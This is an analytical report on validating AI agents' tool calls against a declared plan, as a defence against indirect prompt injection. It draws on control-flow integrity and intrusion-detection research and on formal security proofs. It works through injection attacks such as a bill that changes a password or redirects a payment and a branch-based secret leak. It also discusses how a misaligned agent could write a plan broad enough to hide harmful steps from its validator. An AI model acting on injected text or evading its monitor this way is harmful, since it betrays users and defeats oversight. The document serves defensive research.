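# Declared Plans as a Runtime Check on AI Agents

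## What a declared plan is meant to catch

Before an AI agent starts a task, a person or program fixes a declared plan, which is a record of the actions the task should need. Software can then compare each action the agent proposes with the plan and block or flag any deviation, meaning an action the plan does not allow. Researchers have developed these checks mainly against attackers who hide instructions in text that an agent will read. The checks might also catch an agent that acts against its user's wishes without an attacker's involvement, although the plan is then much weaker evidence.

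### How an agent acts

An agent here means a language model that works on a task in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions for things like running a command or searching the web. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run one named function with particular arguments. If it replies with a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops at the final message, which can come after hundreds of tool calls.

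The model only writes requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that other software runs every operation, so a check can run between a request and its execution, though it protects only against actions that pass through it. Developers can't always place a check there. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the developer's program normally receives the request and the result together, too late to block anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a system that restricted its agents' direct network connections but had a related gap, because a package service could still send unauthorized requests on their behalf.

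Everything the model reads also ends up in one place. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of the next action as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

where *f* is the language model, *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the list of earlier actions with whatever each one returned, and *M*ₜ is any memory the agent keeps between tasks. The user wrote *p*. Anyone at all may have written the web page or email that now forms part of *Tr*ₜ₋₁, and the model conditions on both when it picks an action.

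### Instructions hidden in data

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the attack that exploits this, indirect prompt injection, and demonstrated it on real systems, including Bing's chat assistant. An attacker with no direct access to the agent plants instructions in data the agent is likely to retrieve. If the agent then carries out the attacker's task, the attacker has hijacked it. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a web page with text invisible to people that tells an agent to share the user's emails or empty a bank account.

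Prompt injection has no clean fix inside the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that detectors, special training and marking of untrusted text all try to separate instructions from data in a technology that has no such division. OpenAI wrote in December 2025, as Fortune reported, that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion fraudsters use on people. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases will struggle with an injection that reads like normal correspondence. A plan-based check avoids that problem because it examines the agent's action and can ignore the text that prompted it.

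### Paying a bill

In one request from AgentDojo, a test suite by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a user asks a banking assistant to pay the bill in the file "bill-december-2023.txt". The declared plan is to read the file and then send the money.

In attack A, hidden text in the file instructs the agent to change the account password to one the attacker knows. The validator, which compares proposed actions with the plan, blocks the call to change the password because the plan does not list that function.

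If the bank forbade the assistant to change passwords, it would also block users who want a new one. Siu and colleagues argue that whether an action is secure depends on its context, since the same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup in one session and sabotage in another. A permanent rule has to treat both sessions the same way, while a plan written for each task can allow the command in the first and forbid it in the second.

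In attack B, the hidden text changes the payee's account number. The agent makes both planned calls in the right order, reading the file and then sending the money, but one argument is wrong. The plan could not have contained the correct account number, because the user never typed it and the planner, the component that writes the plan, had not opened the file. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this same bill to illustrate tasks in which the user names the action but leaves the amount or the recipient to outside content.

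In security terms, attack A changes the control flow (which actions run and in what order), while attack B changes the data flow (which values reach which arguments, and where those values came from). *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) makes much the same distinction between hijacked functions and hijacked arguments. Its example of a hijacked argument is easier to catch than the bill, though. A user asks the agent to delete the temporary folder, and an injection substitutes a system directory. The user's request specifies the folder, so a planner can record it and a validator can detect the change. With the bill, the validator has nothing to compare the account number against.

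Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools required for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack. That figure may not hold outside this one benchmark, because real attackers choose their targets, and one who knew of the plan would presumably prefer attack B.

Some attacks get past a declared plan because they involve no call or argument that violates it. For example, a hotel listing might contain text that makes the agent recommend that hotel. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, treat this as a failure of judgment. They state the missing property as *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*), meaning that for a request *q* and data *d*, the agent's decision *J* should stay the same when someone adds irrelevant text *δ* to the data. They also describe malicious tools, such as an image generator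 with hidden code that copies the user's login keys. A plan that lists "generate image" permits that call regardless of what the tool's code does.

### Hijacked agents and misaligned agents

The agent might also change the password with no attacker involved. In this report, misaligned behaviour means action against the user's intent that comes from the agent itself. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studies both attacks and misaligned behaviour in agents that operate a computer. It counts an action as aligned, even if inefficient or unsuccessful, when it serves the user's instruction, causes no unauthorized or undesired consequence, and can reasonably be read as contributing to the task. Of the 2,264 actions in the test set, annotators labelled 1,000 as misaligned in the paper's broader sense: 562 followed an attacker's instructions, 210 did harm through the agent's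 own failings, and 228 were merely irrelevant.

These proportions do not show how often each kind happens. Of the attacked sessions, Ning and colleagues kept only those in which the attack succeeded. Harmful actions without an attacker were too sporadic to collect in quantity, so the researchers inserted artificial ones into ordinary sessions. Their internal category consists of mistakes, such as faulty reasoning. An agent that secretly pursued its own aim would be a harder case, and the test set was not built around such agents.

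A password change looks the same to a validator whatever caused it, but how far the plan can be trusted depends on the cause. If the threat is an outside attacker, the planner can work from the user's request alone, before anything opens the file. Gong and Deng give their planner only the instruction and the tool descriptions, and they treat the instruction as the root of trust. The attacker cannot write to such a plan, so a mismatch between the plan and the agent's actions is good evidence that something has gone wrong.

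If the agent itself is the source of the harm and also wrote the plan, it can describe the harmful step as something harmless or make the plan broad enough to cover it. Actions that match the plan then show only that the agent was consistent. A departure would still deserve attention, but a capable agent that wanted to avoid attention would not need to depart from the plan.

Using a separate model for planning helps to the extent that it does not share the agent's faults. Gong and Deng used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agent and for every part of the defence. This is reasonable against injection, because the planner is protected by not having read the untrusted content, but it would be a poor defence against a misaligned model. Most published tests do not address misalignment because they assume the model can be trusted. Ma and colleagues, for instance, state that they trust the user, the model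 and the software around it, and distrust only the content that tools return. A low rate of successful attacks under that assumption is therefore no evidence about misaligned agents.

### Choices that every design makes

The plan may be written by the user, the developer, a separate planner or the agent. Codex, for example, has a tool that lets the model update its own task plan, as Bolin shows. That may well help the model organise its work, but a plan that the agent can rewrite at any moment is not a fixed standard for judging the agent. Who writes the rules also tends to determine how strictly they are enforced. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that end users' rules usually become plain-language text that the model is supposed to obey, whereas software can enforce developers' rules mechanically. Of 14 policy layers in commercial products,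 5 relied on the model's own compliance, which an injection can directly subvert.

Designs also differ in what the planner has seen. A planner that has read no untrusted text cannot pass on an attacker's instructions, but it also cannot plan for what the text may legitimately require. This matters little in the bill example. Ma and colleagues also describe a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, for which the planner can specify almost nothing beyond "read the list".

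Plans also differ in their level of detail. A plan might be a set of permitted tools, an ordered list of calls, a list with arguments, or a complete program. With only a set of permitted tools, the banking assistant could send money twice. An ordered list would rule out the second payment, and a list with arguments could add the name of the file but would leave the payee blank. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but a malicious calendar entry can still rewrite the body of the message. A more detailed plan catches more attacks but also flags more harmless variation. In an example from Gong and Deng, a planner writes a date as "last_week" and an agent writes "lastweek", so an exact comparison fails.

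Finally, the designer must decide what the system does after a deviation. It can block the action, ask the user, consult a second model or permit replanning, which means changing the declared plan during execution. *SIEVE* (2025) sorts proposed actions into pass, deviation and unresolved, and sends the last two to an adjudicator. The plan changes only if the adjudicator approves or the user confirms. Ning and colleagues' system returns an explanation to the agent and lets it propose something else, up to a retry limit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions when asked.

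### Preventing a deviation and detecting one

Some designs make deviation impossible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the simplest version, the model chooses its tools before it reads anything and the rest are disabled, so it can no longer call the password function. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this "tool filter" with GPT-4o and found that it lowered the success rate of attacks to 7.5%. It worked well largely because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require writing. Plan-then-execute designs go further and run only the steps in the plan.

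Detection lets the agent propose anything and checks each proposal. If a language model does the checking, the protection is heuristic, because an attacker can still succeed by deceiving both models, though this is harder than deceiving one. But a validator that compares tool names exactly and rejects every unlisted tool blocks those tools as firmly as removing them would. It becomes heuristic only when a model decides whether an altered argument is acceptable.

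Prevention leaves tasks unfinished when the plan omits a necessary step. Detection can let an attack through or stop legitimate work, but it also produces a record. If the record shows that an agent tried to change a password while paying a bill, the operator has a reason to inspect the file, and perhaps the agent.

### How researchers measure the result

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent completes the attacker's task. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure utility without an attack (benign utility) and with one (utility under attack). AgentDojo counts a case towards utility under attack only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. If a validator ends the whole session when it detects the password change in attack A, the attack fails, but the bill is left unpaid. Utility under attack therefore falls, and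 an attacker who only wanted to obstruct the user would have succeeded.

A false positive is a legitimate action or session that the check flags or blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that are flagged or blocked. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts actions or sessions. If a validator wrongly stops 1% of legitimate calls, and the errors are independent, a task of 20 legitimate calls has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful stop.

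AgentDojo is now commonly used to measure these quantities. Its first version contains 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four simulated settings. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting yields 629 injection cases.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Injection cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
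| Slack (team messaging, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The agent runs a real loop in each case, and its calls change the simulated accounts. The benchmark places the injected text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the accounts to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well. The US AI Safety Institute later extended the benchmark (Inspect Evals, *AgentDojo*). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) counts more than 900 pairs of user and attacker tasks.

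An agent can have a low attack success rate on AgentDojo without a good defence. Ma and colleagues found that the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so any defence would have looked excellent on that model. The tasks may also make declared plans in particular look better than they are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) object that the user tasks in such benchmarks are simple and never open-ended, and that the outside text never contains instructions the agent should follow. Their replacement has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and it requires agents to plan as they go. A planner that must commit to a plan before reading anything has a much harder job there than it does with the December bill.

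## What control-flow integrity and intrusion detection showed

From the 1990s, computer security researchers built checks that compared a running program with a record of what it ought to do. These checks were for ordinary programs. Some constrained the jumps inside a program, while others monitored its requests to the operating system. Attackers found ways to do harm without departing from the record, and most of these have a counterpart in agents.

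### Checking jumps against a graph

A compiled program is a list of machine instructions, and a jump moves execution from one place in the list to another. Most jumps have a fixed destination, but some look it up while the program runs, as when a function returns to whichever part of the program called it. An attacker who finds a memory bug can overwrite the stored destination and take over the program's behaviour. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed preventing this by requiring execution to follow a path in a graph determined ahead of time.

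Their software analyses the compiled program to obtain the graph. It then writes a numerical label at each place where a computed jump may land and inserts a check before each computed jump. If the destination does not carry the expected label, the program aborts.

Their worked example is a function called sort2, which sorts two lists by calling a general function, sort, once for each. It passes lt ("less than") as the comparison for the first list and gt ("greater than") for the second. All the jumps need a check except the calls from sort2 to sort, which have a fixed destination.

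| Computed jump | Label required | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|
| sort calls the comparison function | 17 | Start of lt; start of gt |
| lt or gt returns | 23 | The point in sort just after that call |
| sort returns | 55 | The point in sort2 after the first call; the point after the second |

Suppose an attacker overwrites the reference to the comparison function to point to a function that runs system commands. That function does not begin with label 17, so the program stops. If the attacker instead replaces lt with gt, the check passes and the first list is sorted in the wrong order. Label 55 also leaves a gap. When the second sort finishes, an attacker could send execution back to the point after the first call, and the program would sort the second list again. Abadi and colleagues closed this gap with a shadow stack, a protected record of the function calls still in progress,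 which makes every return go to the most recent caller.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker controls all of the program's data memory. It assumes that the labels occur nowhere else in the code, that the program cannot modify its own code, and that it cannot execute data as code. On standard benchmarks the checks made programs 16% slower on average and 45% slower at worst. The researchers also examined a number of known exploits by hand and concluded that the checks would have stopped all of them except the Nimda worm and a few like it. Those exploits relied on a program misreading an input string and launching a command shell, which the permitted graph allows.

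### Learning normal behaviour or deriving it

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file. It resembles an agent's tool call more closely than a jump does, because a program needs system calls to do almost anything to the rest of the computer. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the system calls that programs made in normal use and treated unfamiliar sequences as a sign of attack.

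A small example from the paper starts with this normal sequence of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The method records which calls follow each call one, two and three places later. If a new run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap", four of its pairs are missing from the database. A sequence of *L* calls with a maximum distance of *k* contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs. With *L* = 8 and *k* = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

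To build a database for the mail program sendmail, Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 artificial messages covering as many legitimate variations as they could think of. These generated more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries. Normal behaviour was very regular, so attacks stood out. With a window of 11 calls, successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%. However, a harmless fault in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other had a rate of 2.3%, well above that of the least visible attack, because the method measures only how unfamiliar a run is.

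A learned database also depends on where it was learned. In a later review, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008), Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji compared databases for the same printing program at two universities. Only 29% of the sequences from one site also occurred at the other. They count this diversity as a strength, since an attack tailored to one site may fail elsewhere, but a database built at one site would also raise many false alarms at another.

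In 2001, Wagner and Dean instead derived the allowed sequences from the program's source code. If a model covers every path the program can take, a correct run can never set off an alarm. But the model may also accept paths that no correct run takes. In the sorting example, a model that does not track which call to sort is in progress would let execution enter sort from the first call and return to the code after the second. Giffin, in *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, built models of this type from compiled programs and warned that an imprecise one may accept attack sequences as valid. The most precise models had required too much computation to be practical.

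A model derived from a program's code has a further weakness, which better analysis of the code would not remove. It includes features that hardly anyone uses, such as debugging access that an administrator forgot to turn off, because they are legitimate paths through the program. Forrest and colleagues point out in their 2008 review that attackers often exploit these paths, and that a database learned from normal use would flag them.

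### Attacks that cause no mismatch

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave the general condition under which an attacker can escape a sequence checker. Let *A* be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and *M* the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

The attacker can enlarge *M* by finding equivalent versions of the attack, for example by adding calls that have no effect. In one attack that the 2008 review describes, 128 such calls hid 8 harmful ones. The defender can shrink *A*, but shrinking it too far excludes legitimate runs. The review also lists obstacles for the attacker, who needs a way to insert code and fairly exact knowledge of what is normal on the target machine. Its authors nonetheless accept that someone who can corrupt a program's memory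 can probably evade almost any system-call monitor used as the only defence.

Mimicry changes the sequence of calls until it looks normal, but an attacker may not need to change the sequence at all. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) tested whether corrupting ordinary data was enough to compromise widely used servers for file transfer, remote login and web pages. They targeted configuration settings, user input that had already passed validation, the stored identity of the logged-in user, and variables that hold the result of a security decision. Each attack they built left the program's control flow intact and was as severe as a conventional attack through the same bug. Chong's survey, *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025), concluded that the threat had still not received an adequate response.

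The graphs may have been too loose, so Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, considered the strictest graph possible, which includes a jump only if some harmless run of the program makes that jump. They knew of no way to build such a graph in practice, so real systems would do worse. Even with this graph, powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six programs they examined. Adding a shadow stack removed the attacker's ability to run arbitrary code in three of the six. Each jump in a bending attack is permitted, but the whole run may be one that never happens legitimately. Replacing lt with gt in the sorting example is a very mild case of this.

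Carlini and colleagues also criticised a common measure of these defences, the average reduction in the number of places a jump could reach. In a program with 10 megabytes of code, a 99% reduction still leaves 100,000 possible destinations, which is usually far more than an attacker needs. A similar measure can make a declared plan look safer than it is. AgentDojo's banking assistant has 11 tools, and a plan for the December bill that permits only two of them removes 82% of the choices. One of the two remaining tools sends money, and an attacker needs only that tool for attack B, in which the file names the wrong account.

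### From programs to agents

The parts correspond fairly closely.

| Control-flow integrity | System-call monitoring | Declared plan |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of permitted jumps | Learned or derived set of call sequences | Plan |
| Computed jump | System call | Tool call |
| Label check before the jump | Monitor in the operating system | Validator |
| Shadow stack | Memory of earlier calls | Record of completed steps |
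| Program aborts | Alarm or delay | Block, question to the user, or replanning |
| Corrupted data, intact control flow | Altered arguments, normal sequence | Wrong payee in a planned payment |

The graph for the bill has a single path: start, read the file, send the money, finish. A password change is not on that path, so the validator stops attack A just as a label check stops a jump to the command function. A record of completed steps prevents a second payment, much as the shadow stack prevents the second list from being sorted twice.

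The three assumptions behind control-flow integrity are also useful for judging an agent system. Just as a program must not modify its own code, neither the agent nor anything it reads should be able to modify the plan or the validator. The unique labels correspond to tools with a narrow, definite function. A tool that runs arbitrary commands doesn't meet this condition, because a plan that includes it allows almost any action.

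The remaining assumption, that data never runs as code, fails for a language model because hidden text in a bill can act as an instruction. A validator can still work if it assumes that the attacker may control the model completely, as Abadi and colleagues assume for data memory. It must then base its decision on the plan and the proposed call, using code that the attacker cannot influence. A validator that is itself a language model and reads the same bill does not meet that condition.

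### Where the correspondence breaks down

A compiled program contains all its legitimate paths before it starts. An analysis can include every one of them, and a mismatch then proves that something has interfered with the program. An agent has no comparable set of paths, only a plan that predicts, normally using a language model, what a task will require. A mismatch may mean that an attacker has intervened, or that a file was in a different folder from the one the planner expected. Control-flow integrity could reasonably abort at the first violation because it raised no false alarms, but a check against an agent's plan can raise them.

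In this respect a plan is more like the databases Forrest and colleagues learned in 1996, though it is usually based on less evidence. They had over a million calls from the program they were monitoring, while a planner given a new request may have only a list of tools and one sentence from the user.

The developers of system-call monitoring responded to false alarms by building pH, a system described in the 2008 review that delayed suspicious calls instead of blocking them. An isolated anomaly caused a delay too short to notice, while a cluster of anomalies caused delays that grew exponentially, to hours or days in real attacks. This worked against attacks that needed many unusual calls in succession. It would protect a bank customer much less, because an agent can do all the damage in one call. Delaying an unplanned payment helps only if someone reviews the payment in that time.

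A plan does have one advantage over a program's graph. It covers a single task, so the plan for paying a bill can leave out the password function. The learned databases had the same advantage over models derived from source code, but a plan doesn't require weeks of recordings.

Arguments are a bigger problem for agents than they were for programs. Chen and colleagues needed a memory bug to corrupt a server's data, and a programmer can fix a bug. The attacker who alters a bill needs no bug, because the agent has to read the bill to do its task. An agent's tools also tend to be few and general, so whether an action is harmful depends largely on its arguments, such as who receives the money or what the email contains. A check on control flow alone therefore covers a smaller share of the possible harm in an agent than in a compiled program.

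Checking an agent's calls against a declared plan can satisfy two older security principles but not a third. Complete mediation requires every action to pass through a check, which a validator placed in front of all tools provides. Least privilege requires each task to have only the permissions it needs, and a plan supplies these for each task. The Biba model, a formal rule from the 1970s, requires that untrusted data not influence trusted operations. A list of permitted calls does nothing to enforce that rule, as attack B shows.

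Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, applies all of these principles to tool calls. The system's main rule is

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*

where *W* is any text an attacker could have written, *X* is a protected part of a tool call, such as the tool's name or the recipient, and *D* is a value that trusted code has extracted, validated and approved for that one part. An error log may therefore supply the path of a file to repair, but it may not choose the tool or mark the repair as approved. The decision to make a call at all needs separate authority. This matters because a call can consist entirely of trusted words and still occur only because an attacker's text prompted it.

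Under this rule, the hidden text in the bill could not trigger a password change. The payee's account number is harder to protect. Trusted code would have to approve a number taken from the file, and a developer has to decide what that code should accept. Attack B succeeds if the code accepts any well-formed number. Accepting only accounts the customer has paid before would stop attack B, but it would also block the first genuine bill from a new supplier. The rule is an improvement because it makes the developer decide this openly, but it cannot determine whether the bill is genuine.

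In a test on 400 programming tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised argument, effect or call getting through, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks. The other 169 do not show how much the check alone reduced completion, because the test counted both malformed model output and rejected calls as failures.

This work on ordinary software assumes that the program's author meant well. Wagner and Dean took the source code as the definition of legitimate behaviour, and Abadi and colleagues did the same with the compiled program. If someone applied control-flow integrity to malware, the graph would include the harmful paths, and the checks would ensure that the malware ran exactly as written. A validator that checks an agent against a plan the agent wrote has the same limitation, because harmful actions pass if the plan includes them.

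## Writing the plan before any untrusted text is read

Most plan-based defences rely on an argument about timing. If the planner finishes before anything opens the bill, the text in the bill cannot have affected the plan. The argument has three premises:

1. The planner reads only the user's request *q* and the tool definitions *D*, so the plan is *π* = *P*(*q*, *D*).
2. The attacker can write neither *q* nor *D*.
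3. The plan stays fixed once the agent starts reading untrusted text.

The plan is therefore the same whatever the attacker writes. Showing that the attacker also cannot add an action requires a fourth premise, that software lets through only the calls the plan allows. These premises do not guarantee a correct plan, because the planner can misread the request even when there is no attacker.

### What the premises require

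The first premise requires a planner with an empty session. In a long conversation, the agent may have read a web page for an earlier request, and the page is still in its context when the user asks it to pay a bill. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) adds that a fresh session must clear everything the model has kept from untrusted content, not only the visible text.

Whether the second premise holds depends on who can write to each source. A user who pastes an email into the request has put someone else's text into *q*. Dongol's example is the user's own calendar, which is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. Tool definitions are fairly safe if the bank's developers wrote them, but much less safe if they come from an outside supplier.

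The third premise rules out replanning in response to what the agent reads. Progent, a defence that derives a policy of minimal permissions from the user's request, can update that policy during a task. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tested Progent with updates switched off, which satisfies the premise but leaves the agent unable to proceed if the first policy omitted a permission it needs.

The fourth premise requires complete mediation, which means the validator must check every read as well as every call. If the agent issues several calls in parallel, the validator must still decide on them one at a time. An agent with a browser outside the validator's control does not meet this requirement.

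### Forms a plan can take

A validator can catch only the deviations that the plan's form can express. For the December bill, the four main forms compare as follows.

| Deviation | Set of tools | Ordered list | List with arguments | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the password | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Paying twice | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Reading a different file | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
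| Taking the account number from another document | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Paying an account number the attacker wrote into the bill | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An ordered list allows one payment but does not specify which one. If an injection makes the agent pay the attacker right after reading the bill, that payment uses up the only one in the plan, and the validator blocks the real one. Dongol proves that this can happen to an email assistant with a budget of one message. The injected message leaks a secret and uses up the budget, which blocks the planned reply.

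Real systems mix these forms. According to *MetaPI* (2026), DRIFT uses the task and the tool definitions, but never a tool's output, to write an ordered list of calls and a checklist for each argument. It also classifies each tool by whether it reads, writes or executes. The validator allows unplanned calls to read-only tools, so the planner does not have to predict every lookup. If DRIFT cannot build a plan, it denies every call.

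A program can also state where a value comes from. A plan for the bill might be:

```
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
payee, amount = extract(bill)
if payee in known_payees:
    send_money(payee, amount)
else:
    ask_user(payee, amount)
```

Here "extract" is a language model without tools that returns two values. The payment can use only an account number taken from this bill. A program can also contain a loop, so it can pay every bill in a folder even though the planner does not know how many there are. CaMeL, a defence that runs plans of this kind, can add security policies, but *MetaPI* used CaMeL's default policy, which allows every call, so all the protection in that test came from the structure of the plan.

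Branches in the plan give the attacker some influence, because the text of the bill determines which branch runs. The attacker still cannot add a branch, but the choice between two harmless ones can reveal a secret. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan gives an email and the user's private notes to a model without tools, then sends the email's author a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both messages pass a check on their contents. An injection in the email can make the answer depend on the notes, so the number that arrives tells the attacker something about them.

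### The formal model

Dongol's November 2026 study turns the timing argument into computer-checked theorems. In its model, a plan is a finite list of commands, each of which reads trusted or untrusted data, calls a tool, computes a value, jumps to another command or starts a fresh session.

The formal model compares two agents that run the same plan under the same monitor, which acts as the validator. The reference agent uses untrusted text as data but never follows instructions in it. The language-model agent may make an injected call instead of the plan's next step, and the plan then resumes where it was. The attacker chooses which texts the language model treats as instructions and at which steps it follows them, so the proofs do not assume that the language model has any resistance to injection.

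For a run *r*, let Sec(*r*) be the user's private inputs, Act(*r*) the untrusted texts that the agent read, and Obs(*r*) the calls the attacker can see. Two runs form a leak when the attacker supplied the same texts and saw different things:

leak(*r*₁, *r*₂) means Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂)

The difference must then come from the user's data. The language-model agent *O* is relatively secure with respect to the reference agent *V* if

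for all runs *r*₁, *r*₂ of *O* with leak(*r*₁, *r*₂), there are runs *v*₁, *v*₂ of *V* with leak(*v*₁, *v*₂) and Sec(*v*ᵢ) = Sec(*r*ᵢ)

where each *v*ᵢ starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as *r*ᵢ. In words, an injection may reveal only what the plan could already have revealed to someone. Suppose a user lets an assistant send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar is acceptable under this definition, because a genuine request would have obtained it too. An injection that also obtains a password reset code is not, because no email makes the reference agent send one.

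The definition is lenient in that the reference agent may use a different attacker text for each pair of secrets. If the plan has the agent tell a correspondent whether a guessed code is right, the agent still counts as secure when an injection makes it send the entire code, because for any two codes, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol also gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

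The main theorem concerns a monitor that holds a set *C* of usable tools and allows a call to tool *t* only if *t* ∈ *C*. When the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor removes a fixed set *R*:

*C* ← *C* \ *R*

Dongol calls this a fence. If *R* contains every tool that an injection can call, and no later trusted input restores any of them, the agent is relatively secure for every plan. In outline, the proof is that the monitor denies each injected call without any visible effect, the reference agent waits during that step, and the two agents then continue identically.

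The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so it does not cover a model whose choice to follow one depends on a secret. The basic result applies to runs that end and to an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A monitor that denied everything would also pass, so a security proof needs a separate measurement of how many tasks the agent completes.

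### Why the restriction must come before the first read

Dongol compares three plans that differ in when they disable the tool for sending messages. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then disables the tool, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is disabled. If it disables the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected call can still send private data left in memory from an earlier session. The plan is secure against every single-call injection only if it disables the tool before opening the email.

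The term "fence" comes from processors, which sometimes run instructions ahead of time and can leak data by doing so. A processor fence can go immediately before the instruction that would leak data, because that instruction is already in the program. A prompt injection introduces a new tool call, which the model may make at any point after reading the injected text, so the fence has to come before the model reads the text.

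The same problem arises when an agent processes one email after another. If the agent gets its tools back for the second email while the first is still in its context, an injection in the first email can still influence how it uses them. The agent needs a fresh session before the monitor restores its tools.

### What the theorem says about the bill

A definition based on leaks can miss a hijacked payment, which may reveal nothing private. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) adds a test of what the attacker can cause. Roughly, if untrusted text changes what the agent does, the reference agent must be able to take the same actions in the same order, with the same trusted inputs, after reading some other text.

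Under this test, an injection that makes the agent delete an email or send an extra payment is a violation, because no invoice makes the reference agent do either. The test allows an injection that replaces the payee, because the reference agent would pay the attacker's account if the invoice named it. Attack B is therefore acceptable by definition. The formal treatment can guarantee that an agent follows its plan, but a plan to pay whoever the invoice names is unsafe even when the agent follows it.

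Dongol applies the test to an AgentDojo attack in which the bill also contains a request to pay the attacker. The unprotected agent makes both payments and fails the test. A fence that removes the payment tool when the agent opens the bill restores the guarantee, but it also blocks the legitimate payment. The monitor in this model receives only a tool and its arguments, so it cannot distinguish the plan's payment from an injected one. Restricting payments to a list of known billers keeps most of the service and stops any injected payment to an account not on the list. A second payment to a listed biller would still go through.

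In attack A, the fence doesn't hinder the task, because the plan never needs the password tool. The theorem is most useful when an attacker wants tools that the task doesn't need.

### Text in the planner's context

Many agents retrieve documents before they plan, which breaks the first premise. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker's text reaches the planner. The text looked like an ordinary tool result or document, but was written to replace the goal, reorder the priorities, supply false facts or redefine the planner's role. The study covered nine models and 3,479 episodes in finance, medicine, programming and travel. In each episode, the same model served as planner, executor and critic, and the critic judged whether the result still matched the goal.

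Wang's headline figure is an attack success rate of 68% for GPT-5, the highest of the nine models, and the paper concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable. The measure does not support this well, because it counts an attack as successful when the critic classifies the result as off-goal or unsafe, so a model that detects more corrupted plans gets a higher rate. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had rates of 5% or less for every type of attack, yet their plans changed a great deal. The edit distance between the normal and the attacked plan, as a share of the longer plan's length, averaged 0.45 to 0.77 for these two models, depending on the model and attack, and 0.52 to 0.57 for GPT-5.

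Some of that change could be ordinary variation between two runs of a planner. To check, Wang had two models rate how well 200 plans from GPT-4o and Llama matched the goal. Normal plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had approved scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama, which suggests real but moderate damage. One of the judges was Llama-3.3-70B, so it was not independent when it rated Llama's plans, though the two judges agreed closely.

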